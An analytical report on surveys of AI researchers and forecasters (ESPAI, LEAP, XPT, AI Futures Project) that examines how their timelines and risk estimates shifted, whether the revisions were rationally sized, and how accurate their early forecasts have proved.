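Chance is also unlikely to explain the change between the 2022 and 2023 forecasts. Grace and colleagues tested the full-automation answers of respondents who had supplied years, using a method that sets aside the most extreme answers before comparing averages. A difference as large as theirs would arise by chance only about once in 200 times. The samples for HLMI were more than twice as large as those for full automation. Even the 2023 respondents who supplied probabilities, the form that gives later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37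 in the combined 2022 forecast. The statistical choices that Adamczewski examined could affect the level of both forecasts, but the organisers processed both rounds the same way.

Most of the 13-year shift therefore seems to reflect a real change in what AI researchers thought, or at least in what they were willing to write down. It is harder to attribute that change to ChatGPT, because the survey had no questions about why people held their views or whether they had changed them, and ChatGPT, its successor and the public debate all came within a few months of one another. Many respondents would have known about earlier language models for years, so ChatGPT can't have surprised them as much as it surprised the public. It may have mattered partly by making short forecasts respectable, so that a researcher who privately expected HLMI by 2040 risked less embarrassment by saying so in 2023 than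 in 2022.

Most respondents in 2023 said their area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first, and the median respondent had worked in their area for five years. This fits the idea that they had seen progress speed up. But most respondents in 2016 had also reported faster progress in the second half, and the forecasts then hardly changed for six years.

### Individual milestones

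ESPAI also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. If researchers had revised their general picture of AI, their dates for most of these tasks should have moved as well. Between 2022 and 2023, the estimated dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks included in both rounds and later for the other 11. On average, they moved one year earlier.

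Most of the tasks were already expected soon, so their one-year shift is easier to compare with HLMI's 13-year shift as a share of the expected wait. A task expected in 2030 could not move 13 years earlier. If its date moved from 2030 to 2029 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected wait fell from eight years to six, or by a quarter. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or by more than a third. By this measure, the tasks moved less than HLMI, but not 13 times less.

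Some of the 11 tasks that moved later will have done so through noise, because each task had only about 250 estimates in 2023 and probably far fewer in 2022. Others may have moved because the organisers keep every task from the 2016 round, including any that AI may already have managed. A respondent who doesn't know that AI has managed a task, and thinks of it as "a couple of years off", will give 2024 in one round and 2025 in the next.

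Still, the forecasts for a third of the tasks moved later, which is some evidence against the idea that general enthusiasm produced the results. Stronger evidence is that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner but hardly changed their answers about what would follow it. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI was 10% in all three surveys. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given the same figure for a similar question a decade earlier.

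### The 2024 round and what came after

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It reports 1,580 respondents and summarizes their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that estimates kept moving earlier after 2023, and that the 2023 shift was more than a brief reaction to ChatGPT.

The answers were 21 months old when they were published, and AI had advanced a lot in that time. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and concluded that AI experts had expected too little, though they did better than superforecasters and the public. The 2023 respondents had also given AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize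 problem, within 27 years, and AI has already done so. Researchers surveyed today would know about this progress, so neither 2047 nor any date given in December 2024 should be quoted as the field's current view.

### Extremely bad outcomes

While the dates moved, the typical answer about catastrophe did not. ESPAI asks about it in several ways, and three of the questions have been through more than one round or have a close relative that has:

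| Question | Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median | 5% | 5% |
| | Mean | 14% | 9% |
| | Share giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median | 5% | 5% |
| | Mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control future AI causes the same | Median | 10% | 10% |
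| | Mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |

The median estimate for the probability of an extremely bad long-run effect was also 5% in 2016. Zhang and colleagues got 2% in 2019, but they worded the question differently.

The fall in the mean from 14% to 9% is the only sizeable change, and it is hard to interpret. Respondents moved towards the middle of the scale rather than becoming more optimistic, since the average probability of an extremely good outcome also fell. The direct question about extinction showed no such fall. Only 149 people answered it in 2022, but the sampling error on the change is about four points either way, so a five-point drop would probably have been visible. One possible cause of the fall in the mean is the higher dropout rate in 2022, which would have made that year's average too high if less worried respondents tended to leave early.

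Some researchers refuse to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the 2023 questions and declined. He objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear an existential catastrophe, and that some required him to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. If many sceptics did the same, the published risk estimates are too high. But the central questions were the same in both years, so this would affect the level of the estimates more than the change between rounds. Publicity about the 2022 results could have put off more sceptics the second time, but then the averages should have risen, whereas one stayed about the same and another fell.

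Researchers moved their HLMI forecast 13 years earlier without becoming more worried about it. These answers are consistent, even though an earlier date leaves less time to prepare. The first question in the table is about the long run and has respondents assume that HLMI will exist, so those who think the danger depends on the nature of the machines, and not on the year, have no reason to change their answers. The other two questions have no deadline, so an extinction in 2077 counts the same as one in 2090.

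A question with a deadline would be more sensitive to a change in dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues added one about the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. They hadn't asked this question in 2022, so there are no earlier answers for comparison.

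## How and why one panel changed its estimates

Unlike ESPAI, LEAP surveys the same people each time. Its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question. Panelists again estimated how likely AI was to be at each level of the Technological Richter Scale (TRS) at the end of 2040, about nine months after they first did so in the summer of 2025.

### What changed

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the expected levels of people who answered both times, 264 of whom were experts or superforecasters.

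| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Moving 20 percentage points of probability from Level 7, a technology of the decade, to Level 8, a technology of the century, would raise an expert's expected level by 0.20. So would moving 10 points from Level 7 to Level 9. The average expert's revision was therefore modest, and the average superforecaster's was about twice as large.

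The levels that people considered most likely changed more noticeably. Level 8 was the top choice of 38% of these experts in 2025 and 53% in 2026. Among superforecasters, the most common top choice was Level 7 in 2025, with 38%, and Level 8 in 2026, with 43%. But a small shift in probability can change a person's top choice. If someone gives 36% to Level 7 and 34% to Level 8, moving two percentage points from Level 7 to Level 8 will change her top choice but raise her expected level by only 0.02.

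The average probabilities, which seem to cover everyone who answered in each round, show where the experts' extra probability went.

| Level | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 37% | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| 9 and 10 | 32% | 35% (24% and 11%) | 31.5% (23% and 8.5%) |

Experts moved seven points from the lower levels, four to Level 8 and three to the top two levels. The Forecasting Research Institute does not compare any results with earlier answers in its summary of the ninth survey. The panel's evidence on how opinions change therefore comes, so far, from one question asked twice.

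### More movement than the averages suggest

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of the 264 people (about 195) ended within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40) rose by more than a level, and 11% (about 29) fell by more than a level. The large moves alone are weak evidence that opinion shifted overall, because a split at least as uneven as 40 to 29 would occur almost a quarter of the time if each of those 69 people had been equally likely to rise or fall.

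The averages are better evidence because they include small moves. The net rise across all 264 people was about 60 levels (the exact total depends on how many of them were superforecasters). If the large moves averaged 1.5 levels in each direction, they would account for a net rise of 11 × 1.5, or about 17 levels. The other 195 people, who make up the 74%, would have supplied the remaining 43 levels, a little over a fifth of a level on average. Much of the panel's shift therefore probably came from small revisions.

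Many of the changes also cancelled out. The 29 people whose estimates fell by more than a level lowered the total by at least 29 levels, so others must have raised it by at least 89 to produce a net rise of 60. Altogether, the panelists' estimates moved by at least 118 levels, about twice the net change. The panelists had all lived through the same nine months of AI news, so it is unclear how much of this movement was a response to it.

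### Checking for false change

The comparison uses the same people both times, so dropout can't have produced the rise, but those who left might have revised differently. LEAP's panels have 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, so the comparison leaves out up to 135 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in the second survey, so some of the loss came after the first few months. To cancel a net rise of 60 levels, the missing 135 would have had to lower their expected levels by 0.45 on average. That seems unlikely, but smaller falls would still make the true shift smaller than the published one.

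Careless answers are harder to rule out for individuals. Even a careful person may answer a vague question differently the second time without having learned anything, just as someone asked twice about a football match might say 50% and then 60%. If each answer contained a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.6 of a level, those errors alone would make about 26% of people move by more than one level, which is the share who did.

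However, random errors push some people's estimates up and others down. Errors of that size would typically shift the average by about 0.06 for the experts and 0.12 for the superforecasters, but the actual rises were roughly three times as large.

Careless answers could have produced the rise if they were more common in 2025. A careless respondent might spread her probability evenly over the six levels, which gives an expected level of 7.5, and such answers could have held the experts' first average down. Researchers could test this by dropping people who rushed through either survey and seeing whether the rise remains.

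Murphy and colleagues also compared members of the public in the first three surveys who had good and poor forecasting records in other studies, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other. That comparison doesn't cover experts or revisions. But superforecasters, who spent the longest on the early surveys and wrote the longest explanations, revised upwards the most, which counts against carelessness as the main cause of the revisions.

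Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme answers to be followed by less extreme ones. Suppose two panelists really believe 7 and 9 but mistakenly answer 6 and 10 the first time. If they answer accurately the second time, one rises and the other falls by one level, and their average is 8 both times. Regression can therefore explain large individual moves but not a rise in the average, unless the researchers had picked people for their low first answers, which they did not do. Researchers can check for regression by seeing whether the people who fell had started high and the people who rose had started low.

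A panelist may also have changed how she interprets the levels. If she decides that social media matters more than she thought and should be an 8, she may raise her rating of AI too, even though her view of AI is the same. Correcting a misreading the second time would have a similar effect. This worry is reasonable because titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably misinterpreted another question in the first survey. Asking panelists to rate a few familiar technologies both times would have revealed such a change.

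Panelists can see one another's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group. The superforecasters' average in 2026 (7.89) was almost the same as the experts' average in 2025 (7.86), so copying the experts could explain their whole rise. But copying can't explain why the experts' average rose too, since both of the other groups were below them. The public's average also hardly changed, though it was the furthest below the experts'.

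Forecasters who revise their estimates after learning from other people's answers have really changed their minds. If a superforecaster raises her forecast after reading a good argument from a computer scientist, her revision is reasonable, but it is not independent evidence about AI. Researchers could measure the influence of other people's answers by hiding earlier results from a random half of the panel.

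Taking the surveys may also have changed panelists' estimates. Between the two rounds, they answered questions about science, robotics, the economy and security. One survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, was designed around the idea that AI could speed up its own development, a common argument for high TRS ratings. Thinking more about that argument might lead a panelist to raise her forecast, even if she saw no new evidence for it. Asking a new sample of experts the TRS question in 2026 would show whether people who hadn't spent months on LEAP's surveys gave lower answers.

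The shorter time left until 2040 should not by itself have raised anyone's forecast. The deadline was the end of 2040 in both surveys, and a panelist in 2025 already knew that nine months would pass. If those months had brought less progress than she expected, her forecast should have fallen, because AI would have less time to catch up. The passage of time could raise forecasts of AI's impact "in fifteen years", because that deadline moves later with each survey.

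Most of these explanations account better for why individuals changed their estimates than for why the averages rose. The rise probably reflects a real change of opinion in both groups, though much of the superforecasters' change may be due to the experts' influence.

### Reasons and causes

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the eighth survey reports how much panelists changed their estimates but not why. In 2025, panelists who gave high ratings had argued that AI could help to improve AI and that people were adopting it unusually fast, so news on either point could have changed the panel's estimates. Some benchmark results had also arrived sooner than forecasters expected.

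Another possible explanation is Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company announced about two weeks before the survey opened but withheld from general release. In the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, panelists who expected governments to soon restrict an AI release treated the company's decision as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. Some panelists were therefore thinking about Mythos within weeks of the TRS question. But they were answering a different question, and a model can be dangerous without changing society as much as electricity did.

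Even if a panelist wrote "I raised my forecast because of Mythos," that would not establish that Mythos caused the change. People often can't tell what changed their minds, and they tend to mention the most memorable event. LEAP panelists also write their explanations to support the forecast they give that day, so one who moves from 7.8 to 8.1 may write almost the same explanation twice without mentioning the change.

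An experiment could give better evidence. The researchers could describe a recent AI result to a random half of the panel just before asking the TRS question. If that half gave answers 0.1 higher on average, the description would have caused the difference, whatever the panelists said about it.

The survey's timing created a weak natural experiment. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result for Mythos on long software tasks. The result was already within the range panelists expected for the end of the year. Answers from before and after that date would be easy to compare, but people who leave a survey until the last weekend may differ from those who answer promptly.

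### A group that publishes its reasons

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, explains its revisions in much more detail. Its best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which superhuman AI arrives during 2027. The group has since moved its forecast dates later and then earlier.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later |
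| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median for the automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 |

An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for research and is harder to achieve. The first two rows also report different statistics, the most likely year (2027) and the median (late 2029). The most likely year is earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, so comparing the two exaggerates how far the group moved in 2025.

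By early 2026 the panel could compare its scenario with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and in July they raised their overall estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

By then, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder earlier by about a year and a half. Eli Lifland, another member of the group, had moved his by a similar amount. The two findings are compatible because progress could run behind the scenario and still be faster than the group had come to expect by December.

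Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added new ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. The one they prefer starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated a factor of 2, or a gain of 1 over working without AI. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which the authors calculate from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027.

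Publishing the calculation lets others see how much each assumption matters, but not why the authors chose it. By August the AI Futures Project had three methods that gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. But the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple calculation before setting his own inputs. They also adjust the model's output by judgement. Brendan Halstead lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% because he thought it was too confident.

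The August update also changed what the group was forecasting. From then on, the authors gave dates on the assumption that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some authors had already been assuming this, although the group's published materials implied the opposite. An author who had been allowing for possible regulation would now give an earlier date even if none of his views had changed.

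Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest revision on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The authors inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

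Kokotajlo had estimated a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. He and his co-authors now expected one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They named METR's report as the biggest influence. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

The authors partly tested their stated reason by rerunning the model and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because such futures usually had slower growth. Simpler calculations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. So the METR figure matters a great deal within the model, but the size of the revision also depends on which model the authors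 believe.

It also depends heavily on one estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If the true figure is 1.3, AI's part in it is even smaller, and the evidence is much less surprising than the estimate the authors reacted to. LEAP's average doesn't show individual reasons, but one report can't move it much unless many panelists find the report convincing.

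### Whether the revisions were the right size

A rational forecaster can't expect to revise her probability in a known direction. If she gives an event 30% today and expects to give it 40% next year, she already has grounds for saying 40%. She can expect to change her mind, as long as the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average out to zero. For example, she might see a 60% chance of a quiet year that lowers her forecast to 20%, and a 40% chance of a breakthrough that raises it to 45%. Her expected forecast is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 45%, or 30%.

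The same rule applies to an average such as LEAP's expected level, but not to a median date. Suppose a forecaster thinks the machine is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2029, 2035, 2045 or 2060, so her median is 2035. There is an 80% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of 2027, in which case the median of the remaining four years is 2040. The dates from the AI Futures Project and ESPAI can move later for this reason without anyone having made a mistake.

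Balanced revisions can still be too large or too small. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a test that doesn't require knowing what the forecaster learned. It compares the movement in her probability, p, with the fall in her uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Uncertainty at any moment is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

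Take someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, then 30%, then 15%.

| Step | Movement | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 0.0400 | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | −0.1200 |
| 30% to 15% | 0.0225 | 0.2100 | 0.1275 | 0.0825 |
| Whole path | 0.0625 | 0.0900 | 0.1275 | −0.0375 |

She moved a fair amount and ended up less certain than she began. A rational forecaster's movement equals her reduction in uncertainty, on average. This forecaster's movement was 0.0625 and her uncertainty rose by 0.0375, so her excess movement is the sum of the two, 0.10.

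Two coin tosses show why a forecast's average movement must equal the average uncertainty removed. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in that chance. If the first coin lands tails, the chance falls to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the uncertainty that the tosses removed.

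One path proves very little. If the catastrophe in the earlier example never happens, the forecaster's probability will end at zero. If it falls there directly from 15%, her total movement will be 0.085, slightly less than the 0.09 of uncertainty she started with. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, or about 48 paths like hers. Uncertainty may also rise for good reasons. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the range of dates for an automated coder, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that the range could easily widen if progress looked slow.

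Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to the geopolitical tournaments in which most superforecasters earned the title. Across nearly 300 events and more than 3,000 forecasters, movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others, so excess movement seems to be a stable habit. The excess can be far larger in surveys of the general population. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found that movement in people's expectations about their wages was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty. Random errors in survey answers inflate this figure, but their simulations suggest that errors alone are unlikely to explain it.

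LEAP's data suit a version of the test that applies to quantities. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for a rational person, the expected squared change in the mean of her forecast equals the expected fall in the forecast's variance. Consider a panelist who gives 5% to Level 6, 20% to Level 7, 50% to Level 8, 20% to Level 9 and 5% to Level 10, a forecast with a variance of 0.8. If she learns steadily until 2040, the variance should fall by about 5%, or 0.04, in nine months. A typical revision to her mean would be the square root of that, or 0.2 of a level.

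The experts' shared rise of 0.20 is about what a rational group with this much uncertainty might show in nine months if its members all reacted to the same news. The superforecasters' rise of 0.39 is nearly twice the typical size, but a change that large could easily happen in an eventful year.

The individual revisions look much too large to reflect learning alone. Of the 264 panelists, 69 moved by more than one level, so the average squared change was at least 0.26. If that movement reflected learning, the panelists would have lost about a third of their uncertainty in a twentieth of the time. Even a panelist whose uncertainty matched the spread of the experts' combined answers, a variance of about 1.3, would have lost a fifth. Random errors and changes in how panelists understood the scale more plausibly explain much of the movement. LEAP could check this by comparing each person's variance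 in the two rounds.

Overreaction may also have contributed. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people revise their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Much AI news is weak evidence about 2040. One more product launch, for example, is little help in judging whether AI will matter as much as agriculture. If its central estimate is right, METR's November report was much stronger evidence about the pace of AI research, and people who dismissed it may have made a bigger mistake than the AI Futures Project did by moving its dates so far.

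### One rise or many

Experts and superforecasters both moving up doesn't show that their 2025 forecasts were irrational. If the nine months brought surprisingly good results, everyone who followed AI should have moved the same way. The 264 revisions would then be closer to one observation than to 264, because they would all be responses to the same news.

A long run of rises would be harder to reconcile with rational forecasting. If the panel's forecasts are rational, and a rise and a fall of the same size are equally likely each year, the chance of five rises in a row is 1 in 32. Once the pattern was clear, panelists could improve their forecasts by adding next year's likely rise in advance. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts towards earlier dates three times in 2026, after a move towards later dates. On the same assumptions, the chance of three moves towards earlier dates in a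 row is 1 in 8.

The sizes of the revisions matter as well as their number. Someone who gives a disaster a 20% chance of happening within the next ten years should lower her forecast to about 18% after a year without one, and keep lowering it each year that nothing happens. Nine small falls in a row would be rational, because each year also carried a small chance of a jump to 100%. A run of rises in LEAP's TRS forecasts could be rational for a similar reason, if panelists thought each year that AI might plateau and that their forecasts would then drop sharply.

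The best evidence of a bias would therefore be an average revision that stays well above zero over many years and many unrelated questions. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better than theirs at detecting such a steady drift. In its first three years, LEAP will probably record only two or three annual changes on the TRS question. Three rises in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, so this question alone can't show in that time whether the experts revise too slowly.

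## How accurate the forecasts have been so far

Some of the forecasts from the XPT, LEAP and similar surveys can now be checked against what happened. Most groups underestimated AI's abilities, but their forecasts of its effects on the wider economy have been more accurate.

### The tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute assessed the XPT's short-run forecasts in September 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute summarises the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

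Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical accuracy overall. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend, neither of which requires knowledge of the subject. These two methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

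The experts' forecasts about AI were more accurate. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
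| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 from superforecasters, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their better results on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

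Forecasters' short-run accuracy did not correlate significantly with their estimates of risk by 2100. However, this test could have missed a modest link, because skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may have little to do with skill at judging AI.

### LEAP's early questions

Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but Todd's October 2026 review covers several of them. He is a member of the panel and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that sceptics were wrong. He also chose which questions to discuss. But he reports his own misses, and other sources help check his figures.

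| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | About $100 billion by July 2026 |
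| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% by 2040 (median expert) | Proofs in autumn 2026 |

FrontierMath is the clearest miss, although the 94% doesn't settle LEAP's question, which is about the original version of the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Errors in the answer key cause correct solutions to be marked wrong, so a score of 94% may be impossible on the original. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the original problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld. The official result could therefore end up closer to the experts' 75% than AI's real ability would justify.

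OpenAI's access to most of the solutions is another reason for caution, although the difference between 52% and 42% was not statistically significant. On a separate, much harder set of FrontierMath problems, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. AI has almost certainly passed the level that the median expert expected at the end of 2030, more than four years early.

Todd says his FrontierMath forecast was 32% for the end of 2026. But Murphy and colleagues list the question's dates as the first day of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so he probably means the end of 2025. The score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which would make his error eight percentage points rather than about sixty.

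The time-horizon question has not resolved yet. METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months. But before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had already doubled the record to 3.1 hours, above the public's forecast and slightly below the other two. Todd had predicted 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track, so the experts' forecast will probably be too low.

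The panel also appears to have underestimated AI-assisted work, mainly because of a bad starting figure. Panelists saw a baseline of 2% of work hours, taken from an early version of a study whose estimates later changed, and expected the share to double to 4%. Murphy and colleagues now put the share in November 2024 at 4.1%, the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. If the later figures are comparable, the share actually grew by about two-fifths, from 4.1% to 5.7%, so the panel overestimated how quickly AI use would grow.

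The revenue figures also need correcting. Axios reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, not the widely quoted $70 billion, which had counted sales through partners in full. Adding the roughly $65 billion that Todd gives for Anthropic in September brings the total to about $115 billion, well above the $90 billion that superforecasters expected by December. Anthropic counts partner sales in full, so the total would be somewhat lower on OpenAI's usual basis. The forecast still looks too low, but by less than the September headlines suggested. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year by September 2026.

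### A solved problem that may count as unsolved

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Only one had been solved when LEAP began. OpenAI published an AI solution to another, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave it less than a 30% chance even by 2040, and Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. According to Todd, the AI researchers who answered ESPAI in December 2024 put the median date for solving a problem of this kind at about 2054. The previous year's respondents had put it roughly four years earlier. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of a solution that year.

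LEAP's scoring may not reflect this. It counts a solution only if the Clay institute credibly reports that AI found it or substantially helped people find it. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, so the 2027 version of the question may resolve as "No", and a forecaster who thought the achievement almost impossible would receive an excellent score. There should be enough time for a report by 2040, so the median expert's 60% will probably look too cautious.

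### Forecasts that held up

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he finds there hasn't been one. In one respect this was an easy forecast, because national economies rarely change course within 18 months, so assuming no change would have given the same answer. But the result is evidence against the view that machines able to solve research mathematics would transform the economy at once.

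A group that follows AI closely also forecast many of the advances of 2025 quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than ESPAI's respondents did.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
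| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

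These forecasters came very close on two of the five benchmarks, overestimated one and underestimated two. Their worst errors were about money and public opinion, for which they had less data to extrapolate. They underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew almost fivefold, and the fastest growth many of them considered was a tripling, which would have brought the true figure to only $19.2 billion.

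Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate on short-run questions than those who expected it later so, as in the XPT, short-run accuracy didn't show whose long-run view to trust.

An earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also produced errors in both directions. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Forecasters have mostly been too low on test scores and, recently, on revenue, but not on everything connected with AI.

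### How many separate tests there have been

A question about 2030 can be settled early only if progress is fast. Suppose a panel makes ten forecasts for 2030, of which five will prove too low and five too high. By 2026, progress may already have exceeded some of the low forecasts, while all the high ones still look possible. Anyone who scored the panel then would conclude that it always underestimates progress. The FrontierMath and Millennium Prize results both have this problem. Epoch AI's survey, whose results were more mixed, doesn't have it because all its questions resolved on the same date.

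The misses are also related to one another. Epoch AI points out that scores on the different benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one general capability. If that capability improves faster than people expected, their forecasts for every benchmark will be too low at once. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts that would provide as much evidence of bias as n related ones:

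n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between the errors, r, is 0.8, ten forecasts are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent forecasts. Ten misses on AI benchmarks in the same year may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

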